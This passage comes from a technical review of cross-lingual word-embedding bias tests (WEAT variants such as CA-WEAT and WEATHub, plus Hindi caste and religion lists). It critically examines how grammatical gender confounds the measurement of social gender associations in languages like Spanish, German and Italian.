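The researchers suggest that Test 6 failed in Swedish because Swedish women work more, with 83% of mothers in full-time jobs, compared with 30% in Germany and 34.8% in Italy. But the Swedish names come from statistics on newborns, so the list has Liam, Noah and Alice where the English one has John, Steve and Donna. Names popular for babies may have weak ties to words like "salary" for reasons unrelated to working mothers.

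## Word lists written or corrected by native speakers

Even a perfect translation keeps the American choice of words, including some, such as "zinnia", that are not household words in Turkey. Two projects therefore gave native speakers a larger role. For CA-WEAT (culturally aware WEAT), España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño asked them to write lists from scratch. For the WEATHub dataset, Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues (2023), in *Global Voices, Local Biases*, had native speakers correct and extend translated lists.

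### Lists written from scratch

CA-WEAT covers only Tests 1 and 2, the two that España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño regard as non-social. They assume that people everywhere prefer flowers to insects and musical instruments to weapons. If so, vectors in every language should show the preference, and a difference in scores must come from the word lists, the text or the model. A difference on a gender test could also come from the society, which makes it much harder to interpret. (Their example of a universal preference is the finding of Arshamian and colleagues that people in different cultures largely agree on which smells are pleasant. For flowers and instruments they rely on earlier papers that call the preference universal.)

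A pilot had 14 volunteers of 11 nationalities, five of whom did not finish. The final version was an online form that asked for 25 words each for flowers, insects, instruments, weapons, pleasant things and unpleasant things. It had no time limit, and the only rule was that the words had to be common in the writer's culture. España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño collected 112 sets of lists in 26 languages and discarded nine that were incomplete or nonsensical. They analysed 82 sets in nine languages: 24 each in Italian and German, 12 in Croatian, 10 in Spanish, five in English, two each in Catalan, Russian and Turkish, and one in Arabic. Many of the volunteers were translation students in Bologna or colleagues in Saarbrücken, so, like the American students, they were not a cross-section of society.

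The original WEAT merges many people's answers into one list per category. CA-WEAT keeps each person's lists separate, so researchers can measure how much the score depends on who wrote them. In a 2023 talk, España-Bonet illustrated the differences with lists of 25 fruits. The American list included pepper, squash and pumpkin, the British list included gooseberry and two kinds of currant, and the Australian list included longan and durian. All three are in English, so a single English list misses some cultural variation.

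### How much speakers of one language disagree

España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño estimate uncertainty in two ways. As with the translated lists, they use bootstrapping, redrawing the words of all four lists at random, with repeats allowed, to show how much the score depends on the particular words. To compare people, they take the median score of all the sets in a language, with an interval based on the ranking of the scores.

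The second method needs many sets. With only two, the interval can't extend beyond the two scores, and the true median would fall outside it half the time. The published 95% intervals for Catalan, Russian and Turkish are therefore far too narrow.

Of the five sets by speakers of American English, three had a bootstrapped interval for Test 1 that included zero in the vectors trained on equal amounts of web text. These three sets could not reliably detect a preference for flowers over insects in English. The table shows Test 1 scores from these vectors for the five languages with at least five sets.

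| Language (number of sets) | Original or translated list | Median of native speakers' sets (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| English (5) | 1.3 | 0.9 (0.4 to 1.0) |
| German (24) | 1.0 | 0.4 (0.0 to 0.9) |
| Italian (24) | 1.1 | 0.9 (0.3 to 1.1) |
| Croatian (12) | 0.9 | 0.7 (0.1 to 1.1) |
| Spanish (10) | 1.3 | 1.0 (0.6 to 1.3) |

The German interval is nearly as wide as the range of the translated lists across nine languages (0.4 to 1.5). A researcher with one German list could have concluded that German text has no bias toward flowers, or a strong one, depending on which volunteer wrote the list.

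España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño also report that the medians vary less across languages than the scores of translated lists do, and take this as a sign that averaging several lists gets closer to a universal value. Their published scores only partly support this. The next table gives the range across the nine languages for three sets of fastText vectors, with the standard deviation in brackets.

| Test and vectors | Original and translated lists | Medians of native speakers' sets |
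|---|---|---|
| Test 1, Wikipedia | 0.1 to 1.7 (0.43) | 0.0 to 1.4 (0.40) |
| Test 1, Common Crawl and Wikipedia | 0.8 to 1.6 (0.22) | 0.5 to 1.6 (0.31) |
| Test 1, equal amounts of text | 0.4 to 1.5 (0.32) | 0.2 to 1.0 (0.26) |
| Test 2, Wikipedia | 1.0 to 1.6 (0.22) | 0.7 to 1.5 (0.27) |
| Test 2, Common Crawl and Wikipedia | 0.5 to 1.6 (0.32) | 1.0 to 1.4 (0.13) |
| Test 2, equal amounts of text | 0.5 to 1.5 (0.32) | 0.7 to 1.2 (0.18) |

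The spread is smaller for native speakers' sets in four rows and larger in two. Some reduction would be expected whoever wrote the lists, because a median of 24 scores varies less than a single score. The comparison therefore supports using many lists, but it doesn't show that native speakers write better lists than translators do.

The native speakers' sets also tend to give lower scores than the translations, though the differences are not significant. If translation damaged a list, the native speakers' sets would be expected to score higher. A likely reason is that the designers of the original test could pick clear cases from words that students had rated, while the volunteers wrote what came to mind. Consistent with this, the original English lists score at or above the top of the interval for the five American sets in all three sets of vectors, on both tests.

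Having many lists also kept España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño from wrongly attributing differences in scores to word frequency. In every language, the translated pleasant words occur two to five times as often in the web text as the unpleasant ones, and such an imbalance can distort cosines. With only the nine original and translated lists, the size of the imbalance seemed to explain about half of the variation in Test 1 scores (R² = 0.493). When they added the 82 native speakers' sets, R² fell to 0.001. On Test 2 it fell from 0.334 to 0.008. Many comparisons of translated tests have no more than nine data points, one per language, which is very few for explaining why languages differ.

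### False confidence from averages

CA-WEAT shows that a score can change a lot with the choice of words, yet the p-values for single lists are often tiny. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak attribute the small p-values to averaging before testing, which hides the variation among the attribute words.

The example below shows what is lost, using the cosines of a flower and an insect with four pleasant words in two imaginary models.

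| Model and word | love | peace | rainbow | sunrise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1, rose | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Model 1, wasp | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model 2, rose | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Model 2, wasp | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Suppose the other flowers resemble the rose and the other insects resemble the wasp, with the same small differences in both models, and the unpleasant words are equally far from all the flowers and insects. Both models then have the same averages, and so the same *d* and p-value. But in model 1 the flowers are closer than the insects to every pleasant word, while in model 2 they are closer only to "sunrise". If the list had contained "diploma" instead of "sunrise", model 2 might show no effect.

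Bootstrapping all four lists, as España-Bonet and Barrón-Cedeño did, would reveal the problem. A random redraw of the four pleasant words omits "sunrise" about 32% of the time, and in those redraws the flowers have no advantage, so the interval for model 2 would include zero. The permutation test can't detect this because it reshuffles only the target words. Its p-value applies to these particular pleasant words, but researchers usually want to draw a conclusion about pleasantness.

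Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak's own demonstration is less convincing. They filled a test of 16 target words and 16 attribute words with random numbers and found an effect size of 1.27 with a p-value of 0.0086, although the data contained no association by design. However, they say they picked this sample because it was unusual, and any test at the 5% level will flag one random sample in twenty. Their analysis of the individual cosines in the same sample is more useful, because it shows much smaller differences than an effect size of 1.27 suggests. The two groups of target words differed by between 0.005 and 0.061 in their distance to one attribute list, and by an amount compatible with zero in their distance to the other.

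They instead use a Bayesian model that starts from rough expectations and updates them with each individual cosine. It gives a range of plausible average distances for the whole list and for each target word. They also add neutral words as controls, to check whether target words are closer to pleasant words than to words in general. On Test 1, the expected attributes were slightly closer to the target words than neutral words were in all three English embeddings they tried. On Test 7 (mathematics and arts), which they could run properly only on vectors from Reddit, they found no systematic difference. They recommend using longer word lists, as WEATHub does.

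### Corrected and extended lists in 24 languages

WEATHub covers 24 languages besides English, including Bengali, Telugu, Thai, Tagalog and two varieties of Kurdish, and keeps the same six tests as XWEAT. Mukherjee and colleagues gave college-educated native speakers the English words next to automatic translations. The annotators corrected mistakes, added male and female forms or alternative translations, and contributed five words of their own per category. For example, the Greek annotator added "anemone" to the flowers, and the Danish one added "chamomile" and "rose hip". Most languages had at least two annotators, but some had only one. CA-WEAT suggests that one person's choices can matter a great deal.

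Some English words become phrases in other languages, especially in Vietnamese and Thai, so WEATHub allows entries of several words. Extra forms and alternative translations can also leave one target list longer than the other, which breaks the original test statistic. If 30 flowers and 25 insects all have the same association score of 0.10, the sums are 3.0 and 2.5, and the statistic shows a difference of 0.5 where there is none. Mukherjee and colleagues replace the sums with means:

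$$S'(X,Y)=\operatorname{mean}_{x\in X}s_x-\operatorname{mean}_{y\in Y}s_y$$

This gives zero in the example. The change doesn't affect the p-value when the lists are of equal length, and it never affects *d*, which already used means. Unequal lists slightly raise the maximum value of *d*, to 2.12 when one list is twice as long as the other.

WEATHub also adds seven tests on five themes: toxicity, ableism (prejudice against disabled people), sexuality, education and immigration. Two of the themes have two versions. The immigration test, for example, compares words for immigrants and non-immigrants with disrespectful and respectful words. Mukherjee and colleagues began with English words, partly suggested by language models, and discussed them with the annotators. They then kept the ten words per category that seemed to apply in the most cultures. This is nearly the opposite of CA-WEAT's approach,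 because it first removes words that matter in only one country.

Results for the new tests vary widely. In DistilmBERT, a small model trained on 104 languages, education words are more strongly associated with high-status words in Hindi, Italian, Telugu, Chinese and English, but with low-status words in French, Punjabi and Turkish. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that not every culture links education with status. A fault in the word lists or the vectors is a simpler explanation, since French text is unlikely to associate education with low status.

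### Is human translation better because it gives larger effects?

To test whether human translators are necessary, Mukherjee and colleagues compared their corrected lists, without the locally added words, with the output of Google Translate. The human translations gave larger effects in most tests, including all six in Korean. The project page for *Global Voices, Local Biases* contains the stronger claim that the effects are "almost always larger". Mukherjee and colleagues therefore recommend human translation for "accurate and fair" measurement.

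The recommendation is sensible, but the argument for it is weak. A larger effect is more accurate only if the true association is at least that large, and nobody knows how large it is. It is reasonable to expect a good list to show a clear preference between flowers and insects, but there is no such expectation for mathematics and gender in Korean. The comparison also uses absolute values, so a list with a strongly reversed effect counts as better than one with a weak effect in the expected direction.

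In German, the gender effect was significant with Google Translate but not with the human translations, local words and gendered forms. By the standard used for Korean, this result should favour Google Translate, yet Mukherjee and colleagues present it as another reason to prefer human data. They may well be right that the German effect was an artefact of poor translation. But if larger and smaller effects both count in favour of human translation, effect size is not the criterion for preferring it. The German comparison also changed three things at once, so it's unclear which of them removed the effect.

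CA-WEAT raises the same problem. Its native speakers' lists mostly gave smaller effects than the translations, so they would be judged worse on effect size alone. A better check would use evidence from outside the vectors, such as other native speakers' ratings of how familiar, unambiguous and pleasant each word is.

### The number of tests

WEATHub's 13 tests in 24 languages give 312 results for each set of vectors. Mukherjee and colleagues publish charts for seven sets, one from fastText and three extracted in different ways from each of two multilingual models, which makes at least 2,184 results. They count an effect as significant if its one-sided p-value is below 0.05 or, for a reversed effect, above 0.95. Each test therefore has a 10% chance of a false positive rather than 5%, and about 218 of the 2,184 results would count as significant even if none of the vectors contained any of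 the associations. Mukherjee and colleagues mention no correction for this.

Many of the effects are surely real, particularly those with very small p-values on Tests 1 and 2. Isolated results that are easy to explain culturally are less reliable. For Test 7 in Tagalog, ten ways of obtaining the vectors gave effect sizes from −0.65 to 0.84, and only one of the ten was significant at the 5% level. A separate model trained only on Tagalog gave a significant reversed effect, associating mathematics with female terms. The Tagalog annotator partly agreed with this association when asked, but one person's opinion, given after the result was known, is weak confirmation.

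Mukherjee and colleagues call WEAT "an inconsistent metric", citing the small number of significant results. That small number could also mean that many of the associations are weak or absent. The contradictory results for the same language are better evidence of inconsistency.

### Caste, religion and surnames in Hindi

CA-WEAT and translations can test only for prejudices that the American lists covered. In *Socially Aware Bias Measurements for Hindi Language Representations*, Malik, Dev and colleagues (2022) built tests for divisions that matter in India. For caste, they used surnames typical of upper and lower castes, taking the lower-caste surnames from a government list of disadvantaged castes. They avoided names such as *Kumhar*, which is both a caste and the word for a potter. For religion, they used Hindu and Muslim religious terms in one test and surnames in another. A fourth test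 compared urban with rural occupations.

They ran two versions of each test on Hindi GloVe vectors. The first used English words translated with Google Translate, including the pleasant and unpleasant words from the American race tests. For the second, they chose Hindi words themselves, based on popular usage and the words' frequency in Hindi Wikipedia. The p-values are in brackets.

| Test | Translated lists | Hindi-specific lists |
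|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and arts, male and female | 0.94 (0.02) | 1.12 (0.01) |
| Science and arts, male and female | 0.27 (0.31) | 1.13 (0.02) |
| Adjectives and caste | 0.72 (0.00) | 1.52 (0.00) |
| Adjectives and religious terms | 1.05 (0.00) | 1.28 (0.01) |
| Adjectives and Hindu or Muslim surnames | 0.93 (0.00) | 1.55 (0.00) |
| Adjectives and urban or rural occupations | −0.08 (0.59) | 1.58 (0.00) |

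The Hindi-specific lists gave higher scores on every test, probably in part because they are better lists. The English science and arts lists include "NASA" and "Shakespeare", which have no settled spelling in Hindi or are uncommon in Hindi text, and Hindi has no single word for "cousin". On the science test, replacing such words changed the result from no significant effect to a strong one.

The gains on caste, religion and occupation need more caution. Malik and colleagues say the new adjectives are popular positive and negative words in Hindi, but they cite the same source for discrimination by religion, occupation and location. If they picked adjectives that people use about lower castes or villagers, a stronger association is almost guaranteed. Such a list is good for testing whether a known prejudice is present in Hindi text, but it can't show that caste prejudice in Hindi (1.52) is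 stronger than racial prejudice in English, where the designers of the lists made no such selection. The translated adjectives also produced significant effects for caste and religion, so local knowledge, which was essential for the names, was perhaps less important for the adjectives.

*Cultural Re-contextualization of Fairness Research in Language Technologies in India* (2022) used a related test, which measured gender bias through the words that two language models predicted after a person's name. One of the models, MuRIL, is designed for Indian languages. The test needed Indian names, rather than American ones, to detect the bias correctly.

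### The other Indian languages

Mukherjee and colleagues extended the Hindi tests to Bengali, Telugu, Marathi, Punjabi, Urdu and Indian English. Most gave no significant result, either with fastText or with BERT-type models. In DistilmBERT, eight results were significant:

| Language | Test | d |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | Gendered words, male and female terms | 0.82 |
| Hindi | Adjectives, religious terms | 0.97 |
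| Hindi | Adjectives, surnames | 1.41 |
| Bengali | Adjectives, religious terms | −1.18 |
| Punjabi | Adjectives, caste names | −1.22 |
| Urdu | Stereotypical adjectives, male and female terms | −1.22 |
| Urdu | Adjectives, caste names | −1.11 |
| Urdu | Adjectives, urban and rural occupations | 1.00 |

Four of the eight are reversed, and the caste effect in Hindi is missing. Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that other Indian languages don't share the stereotypes of Hindi to the same degree. This is plausible for religion, because most Bengali speakers live in Bangladesh, a mainly Muslim country where a prejudice in favour of Hindus would be surprising. The reversed caste results are harder to explain. They may be due to chance, or to a list of caste names that works in Hindi but not in Punjabi or Urdu.

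Work on Konkani, the language of Goa, supports the idea that caste vocabulary is very local. *AmchiBias* (2026) uses sentence pairs instead of WEAT, and a score of 50% means no preference for the stereotype. In English, five models scored between 53.5% and 67.3% on caste, three of them significantly above 50%. In Konkani, MuRIL scored 51.5%, and two other models for Indian languages scored 43.6% and 44.6%. The Konkani scores may be lower because Konkani speakers have their own caste terms, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin and *Chardo* for a local warrior caste, while the models learned mostly from text with the terms used across India. A low score could therefore result from the words being rare in the training data rather than from an absence of prejudice.

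WEAT comparisons are more reliable when the language and the word lists stay the same and only the text changes. Manoj, Rachamalla and colleagues (2025) made this kind of comparison in *BhashaKritika* to check text that language models had written as training data for Indian languages. They compiled lists of 18 to 20 terms per language for gender, caste, race, religion and region, trained fastText vectors on a million samples of each style of Hindi text and compared the styles. Caste effects ranged from 0.56 to 1.09 and were highest in text written from the viewpoint of an invented person. The gender effect was highest in stories (1.58), and the religion effect in how-to guides (1.73).

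Manoj and colleagues also tried to reduce the religious bias in textbook-style Hindi. They replaced about twenty stereotyped passages per target word with passages that reversed the association, and *d* fell from 1.34 to 1.29. They call this a scalable method, but the drop is too small to support that. Elsewhere in the study, the religion effect for generated textbook-style Hindi is 1.3 and 1.14, so the score varies by more than this drop of 0.05 without any intervention. The difference between the generated textbooks (1.14) and the web pages they drew on (1.43) is larger and somewhat more credible.

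### Choosing the categories from the text

In all these projects, people decided in advance which divisions to test. Borah, Garimella and Mihalcea (2025), in *Towards Region-aware Bias Evaluation Metrics*, tried to find the divisions from the text itself. They collected English web pages from six continental regions, with 282,000 examples from three countries in each region, and trained separate word2vec vectors for each. Scores on the standard gender tests varied widely between regions, even though the language, the algorithm and the number of examples were the same. On career and family, North America scored 1.89 and South America −0.57. On science and arts, Africa scored 1.25 and Europe −0.66.

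Borah and colleagues then searched for gender stereotypes particular to each region. A program took the texts in which male or female words clearly dominated, sorted them into topics, and calculated whether each topic leaned male or female. It then paired a female topic with a male one if the first was about as close to "she" as the second was to "he". For Africa, it paired dating advice with religious growth, and for Asia, it paired marriage with Bollywood films.

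Some pairs look like plausible stereotypes, while others reflect whatever happened to be in the sample. North America's list pairs "Reading and fiction" with "Cape Cod news", and South America's pairs "Gender and Social Inequality" with "Colonial Wine Industry". Such pairs arise partly because the matching rule requires the two topics to be equally close to their pronouns, but doesn't require either to be especially close. English web pages are also a poor guide to what most people in South America think.

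Borah and colleagues tested the pairs on people with a sorting task modelled on the Implicit Association Test, using six volunteers in each region except Oceania, where they found none. African volunteers took 2.09 seconds on average when dating advice shared a key with female faces and religious growth with male ones, and 2.81 seconds when the pairing was reversed. For family and career, the times were 1.34 and 1.61 seconds. Reversing the pairing therefore increased the average time by 34% for the local pair and 20% for family and career, which is encouraging, though six people are far too few to represent a continent.

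The WEAT scores for the new topics are less informative. Borah and colleagues calculated them from 500 Reddit posts and 500 United Nations speeches per region, which is very little text for word vectors. They chose fastText because it builds vectors from word fragments and can therefore produce one even for a word that never occurs in the text. The highest African score, 1.89 for music and social media on Reddit, may therefore reflect spelling as much as what people in Africa wrote about men and women.

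## Separating grammatical gender from social association

In Spanish, German and many other languages, every noun has a grammatical gender, including nouns for things that have no sex. The gender of these nouns is mostly arbitrary. For example, the word for "sun" is masculine in Spanish (*el sol*) and feminine in German (*die Sonne*). In such a language, a test that compares science and arts words with male and female words may measure the nouns' grammatical gender instead of a stereotype about scientists. Asking native speakers for better words doesn't help, because the nouns they suggest will have a gender too.

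### How grammar gets into the vectors

In languages with grammatical gender, articles, adjectives and some verb forms change to match the gender of the noun. *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?* (Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg, 2019) gives the example of two Italian words with similar meanings. *Viaggio* ("journey", masculine) occurs near *lungo* ("long"), while *gita* ("trip", feminine) occurs near *lunga*. Because they occur near different word forms, their embeddings are further apart than their meanings justify. *Donna* ("woman") is also feminine, so it takes the same articles and adjective endings as *gita*. Every feminine noun therefore moves a little towards the female attribute words.

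Gonen and colleagues measured the effect on 529 pairs of inanimate nouns, using word2vec vectors from Wikipedia. They compared the average cosine similarity of same-gender pairs with that of different-gender pairs, then did the same for the English translations as a control.

| Vectors | Same gender | Different gender | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.442 | 0.385 | 0.057 |
| English, pairs split by Italian gender | 0.424 | 0.415 | 0.009 |
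| German | 0.491 | 0.415 | 0.076 |
| English, pairs split by German gender | 0.446 | 0.403 | 0.043 |

English nouns have no gender, so the English gaps must come from meaning. Subtracting them leaves 0.048 for grammar in Italian and 0.033 in German. These cosine differences are small, but so are many social associations. On a scale from "she" to "he", the Italian word for "century" (*secolo*, masculine) scores 0.073 and the word for "soup" (*zuppa*, feminine) scores −0.079. In English vectors, "manager" scores 0.06 and "nurse" −0.10.

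### A score that flips between languages

A hypothetical test compares "sun" and "bridge" with "moon" and "key", using male and female words as attributes. In this example, nobody associates these things with men or women, but grammar alone shifts each association score by about 0.05.

| Word | Spanish | Score | German | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | *el sol* | 0.06 | *die Sonne* | −0.06 |
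| bridge | *el puente* | 0.04 | *die Brücke* | −0.04 |
| moon | *la luna* | −0.06 | *der Mond* | 0.06 |
| key | *la llave* | −0.04 | *der Schlüssel* | 0.04 |

In Spanish, the two groups average 0.05 and −0.05 with a standard deviation of 0.051, so *d* is 1.96. In German, *d* is −1.96. Interpreted as social associations, these scores would mean that Spanish and German speakers hold opposite and nearly maximal stereotypes about bridges.

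Real word lists mix genders, so the effect is usually smaller. If grammar shifts each masculine noun by *g* and each feminine noun by −*g*, its contribution to the difference between the two lists' means is

$$g\left[(m_X-f_X)-(m_Y-f_Y)\right]$$

where *m* and *f* are the shares of masculine and feminine nouns in each list. In the usual German translations of Test 7, all eight mathematics words are feminine (*Mathematik*, *Algebra*, *Geometrie* and so on). Of the eight arts words, five are feminine, two masculine and one neuter. The contribution is then −0.625*g*, which pulls mathematics towards women, against the stereotype. (The real pull is probably weaker, because two of the mathematics words are plurals, and German plural articles are the same for all genders.)

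This may partly explain the weak German score in XWEAT, and its rise when Lauscher and Glavaš used English gender words, which have no grammatical gender to match. It can't explain why English target words also scored low with German gender words, so ambiguous words like *sein* are still a problem. Grammar also doesn't explain why Spanish scored far higher than Italian on Test 8, since both languages have six feminine science words and five feminine arts words in the usual translations.

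### Grammar against topic

In *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings*, McCurdy and Serbetçi (2020) compared the two kinds of association directly. They took the subtitles of the same 5,700 films and programmes in English, Dutch, German and Spanish, and trained ten sets of word2vec vectors per language. Dutch nouns are common or neuter rather than masculine or feminine, so McCurdy and Serbetçi grouped Dutch with English.

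One test compared career words and family words, with male and female words as attributes. The other compared masculine and feminine nouns for objects, such as the words for sun and moon. The figures are averages over the ten sets.

| Test | Language | Test statistic | d | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career, family | English | 0.61 | 1.6 | < 0.01 |
| Career, family | Dutch | 0.18 | 1.0 | 0.03 |
| Career, family | German | 1.53 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
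| Career, family | Spanish | 0.13 | 0.10 | > 0.3 |
| Masculine, feminine nouns | German | 2.62 | 1.9 | < 0.01 |
| Masculine, feminine nouns | Spanish | 2.38 | 1.9 | < 0.001 |

(The paper prints the Spanish career effect as "01.0". It must mean 0.10, since a *d* of 1.0 would give a p-value close to the Dutch one.)

In German, the ordinary Cohen's *d* is 6.1 for grammar and 0.9 for topic, although the WEAT effect size makes the effect of grammar look only about twice as large.

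McCurdy and Serbetçi conclude that the career stereotype appears reliably only in English and Dutch. That is a lot to rest on the difference between p = 0.03 and p = 0.08. The German test statistic is in fact the largest of the four, although its *d* is lower than the Dutch one. Raw statistics from separate models are hard to compare, but grammar can produce exactly this pattern. Suppose each list is half masculine and half feminine. Grammar then adds nothing to the difference *D* between the lists, but it increases the spread that *d* divides by:

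$$d=\frac{D}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+D^2/4+g^2}}$$

With *D* = 0.04 and σ = 0.02, *d* is 1.41 without grammatical gender. Adding grammatical gender with *g* = 0.05 lowers *d* to 0.70, although the association between career and men is unchanged. A low score in a gendered language is therefore weak evidence that its speakers are less sexist.

The corpora were also small, at under three million words per language. An algorithm can learn grammatical gender from little text because articles occur in nearly every sentence. Learning the link between "salary" and "father" probably takes much more. The study may therefore overstate how strongly grammatical gender outweighs social association in models trained on larger corpora.

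McCurdy and Serbetçi also made lists of five masculine and five feminine nouns for each topic. Among masculine nouns, the difference between career and family nearly disappeared in both languages (test statistics of −0.03 in German and 0.01 in Spanish). Among feminine nouns, the statistic was 0.80 in German and 0.19 in Spanish, and the German result was significant (p = 0.04). With five words per list, one unusual word could account for much of these results.

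### Changing the training text

McCurdy and Serbetçi's remedy was to lemmatize the training text, replacing every word with its dictionary form so that *lungo* and *lunga* became the same word. The association between masculine nouns and men then fell below 0.2 in every model. However, the career effect also fell in English, which has no noun genders to remove. The procedure had turned "she" into "he", which removed some of the evidence about what men and women do in the films. Lemmatization therefore removes some of the social association that the test is supposed to measure.

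Replacing every word in a corpus with its dictionary form also removes the differences between singular and plural, between tenses, and between the masculine and feminine forms of a job title. Gonen and colleagues avoided part of this loss by changing words only where they serve as context for another word. Each form keeps its own vector, but that vector is no longer learned from gendered articles and adjectives. They measured how much more similar nouns of the same gender were than nouns of different genders, and compared this gap with the one between the same words in English. In German, replacing context words with their dictionary forms removed all of the gap in excess of the English one. In Italian, changing context words to their feminine forms removed 92% of the excess.

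A first version that changed words to the masculine without matching their frequencies removed only 35% of the Italian gap, because feminine nouns were still recognisable by the rare articles around them. For example, *delle* ("of the", feminine plural) has two masculine counterparts, the common *dei* and the rarer *degli*.

The resulting vectors matched human similarity ratings slightly better (the correlation rose from 0.280 to 0.288 in Italian and from 0.343 to 0.356 in German). They are less suitable for measuring stereotypes, because the Italian replacements also include *lui* ("he") and *lei* ("she"). The vector for a profession that occurs mostly near "he" therefore no longer reflects that pattern, although nouns such as *donna* ("woman") remain unchanged.

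### Two gender directions

Other corrections adjust the vectors after training. In *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019) tried to find a direction for social gender that is separate from grammatical gender. They began with pairs such as *hombre* ("man") and *mujer* ("woman"), subtracted one vector from the other, and used principal component analysis to find the main direction of these differences. They then applied linear discriminant analysis to about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns to find the direction that best separates the two groups. This second direction predicts a noun's grammatical gender with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

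The two directions have a cosine of 0.389. They overlap partly because *mujer* is feminine in both senses. Zhou and colleagues subtract the overlap:

$$\mathbf{d}_s=\mathbf{d}_{\text{PCA}}-\langle\mathbf{d}_{\text{PCA}},\mathbf{d}_g\rangle\,\mathbf{d}_g$$

Here **d**<sub>PCA</sub> is the direction from the word pairs, **d**<sub>g</sub> is the grammatical direction, and **d**<sub>s</sub> is the social direction that remains. The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which equals the cosine for vectors of length 1. The subtraction removes about 15% (0.389²) of the squared length of the original direction. Along the new direction, Spanish nouns for things lie near zero, while job titles still lie on the male or female side according to their form.

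Job titles come in pairs, such as *enfermero* and *enfermera* for a male and a female nurse, and Zhou and colleagues use this to measure bias. If *a* is the social association of the job and *g* the shift from the form of the word, the association scores of the two forms are

$$s_m=a+g,\qquad s_f=a-g,\qquad\text{so that } s_m+s_f=2a$$

The shift cancels out. Their own formula compares the absolute values of the two scores, which gives the same result as long as the masculine form leans male and the feminine form leans female. To correct a bias, they move the two forms along the social direction until both are equally far from zero. The table gives their modified test statistic before and after this correction, in total and per job.

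| Language | Jobs | Before | After | Before, per job | After, per job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 58 | 3.69 | 0.31 | 0.064 | 0.005 |
| French | 23 | 2.34 | 0.24 | 0.102 | 0.011 |

These values are differences between sums, not effect sizes, so they grow with the number of jobs. French looks less biased in total but more biased per job. The large drop is unsurprising because the correction equalises almost exactly what the test measures. It removes the social imbalance between the two forms, while Zhou and colleagues deliberately keep the grammatical signal.

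Opposite stereotypes can also cancel out in the total. Suppose the two forms of "nurse" score 0.05 and −0.15, and the two forms of "mathematician" 0.15 and −0.05. Both jobs are stereotyped, but the masculine forms add up to 0.20 and the feminine forms to −0.20, so the statistic is zero. The scores for single jobs are more informative. They correlate at 0.45 with the English scores for the same jobs, which suggests that the method detects a social association.

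### Removing grammar before the test

In 2022, two researchers took the opposite approach. They weakened the grammatical signal in the vectors of several languages, including Polish and Spanish, and then ran WEAT. The basic operation in corrections of this kind is to subtract from each word vector its component along a grammatical direction **g** of length 1:

$$\mathbf{w}'=\mathbf{w}-\langle\mathbf{w},\mathbf{g}\rangle\,\mathbf{g}$$

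After the correction, the association with grammatical gender weakened for over 90% of 10,000 inanimate nouns. The WEAT results also came closer to country-level scores on the Implicit Association Test. This closer match is the best evidence for any of the corrections, because the Implicit Association Test scores don't come from the word vectors. It is still rough evidence, because one language can be shared by many countries, as Spanish is by about twenty.

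Subtraction can also remove part of a real stereotype. With the overlap that Zhou and colleagues found, a social association that lies exactly along the male–female direction would lose about 15% of its strength, measured by inner product. Subtraction can also leave much of the grammatical signal in place. When Gonen and colleagues removed the "he" and "she" direction from Italian nouns, the part of the gap that exceeded the English gap shrank by only 17%, which shows that much of the signal lies outside that direction. They didn't try a direction learned from the nouns themselves, which might have worked better.

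All these corrections treat grammatical gender as noise. Some psychologists have argued that grammatical gender influences how people think about objects, so that German speakers would find a bridge more feminine than Spanish speakers do. If so, removing its effect would delete an association that people have. McCurdy and Serbetçi cite experiments that support this idea and a failed attempt to replicate one of them.

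In language models, a noun's grammatical gender is linked to the adjectives chosen for it, as well as to its articles and endings. *What an Elegant Bridge* (2024) describes a classifier that predicted a noun's gender from these adjectives better than chance. The classifier also worked on a language it had not been trained on, after training on nine others, with all adjectives translated into English. This may be because masculine nouns attract "masculine" adjectives across languages, or because related languages often give the same gender to nouns with similar meanings, which attract similar adjectives.

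### Grammatical gender in contextual models

In *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, Xiao and Li (2026) extended the idea of two directions to BERT-type models of Spanish and French. They put almost 6,000 nouns per language into ten neutral template sentences each, and also collected Wikipedia sentences containing the same nouns. They estimated a grammatical direction from both sources in three ways: linear discriminant analysis, a support vector machine (which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two groups), and subtracting the average feminine vector from the average masculine one.

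They then subtracted the direction from all vectors and calculated two scores. Noun reduction is the share of the gap between masculine and feminine nouns that disappears, and occupation preservation is the share of the gap between pairs like *actor* and *actriz* that remains. The simple difference of averages did best, with 0.93 on noun reduction and 0.82 on occupation preservation. Discriminant analysis, which Zhou and colleagues used, scored 0.44 and 0.87.

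Xiao and Li take this as evidence that the difference of averages captures grammatical gender best. But subtracting the difference between two averages makes them equal, whatever caused the difference. With thousands of nouns, the same will nearly hold for nouns left out of the calculation, so the high noun reduction is close to a mathematical certainty. The paper also defines the scores in two incompatible ways. One definition measures the gap along the direction just removed, where it would always be zero. The other uses the social gender direction, and the published figures only make sense under that definition.

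Xiao and Li report the results of removing the template direction and of removing the Wikipedia direction, but not the cosine between the two, which would be the obvious measure of agreement. The combined score in the table is the harmonic mean of noun reduction and occupation preservation.

| Model | Noun reduction, templates | Noun reduction, Wikipedia | Combined, templates | Combined, Wikipedia |
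|---|---|---|---|---|
| BETO (Spanish) | 0.980 | 0.966 | 0.949 | 0.939 |
| Multilingual BERT, Spanish | 0.977 | 0.970 | 0.870 | 0.884 |
| XLM-R, Spanish | 0.957 | 0.948 | 0.888 | 0.901 |
| CamemBERT (French) | 0.989 | 0.982 | 0.875 | 0.837 |
| Multilingual BERT, French | 0.968 | 0.957 | 0.855 | 0.836 |
| XLM-R, French | 0.980 | 0.964 | 0.855 | 0.860 |

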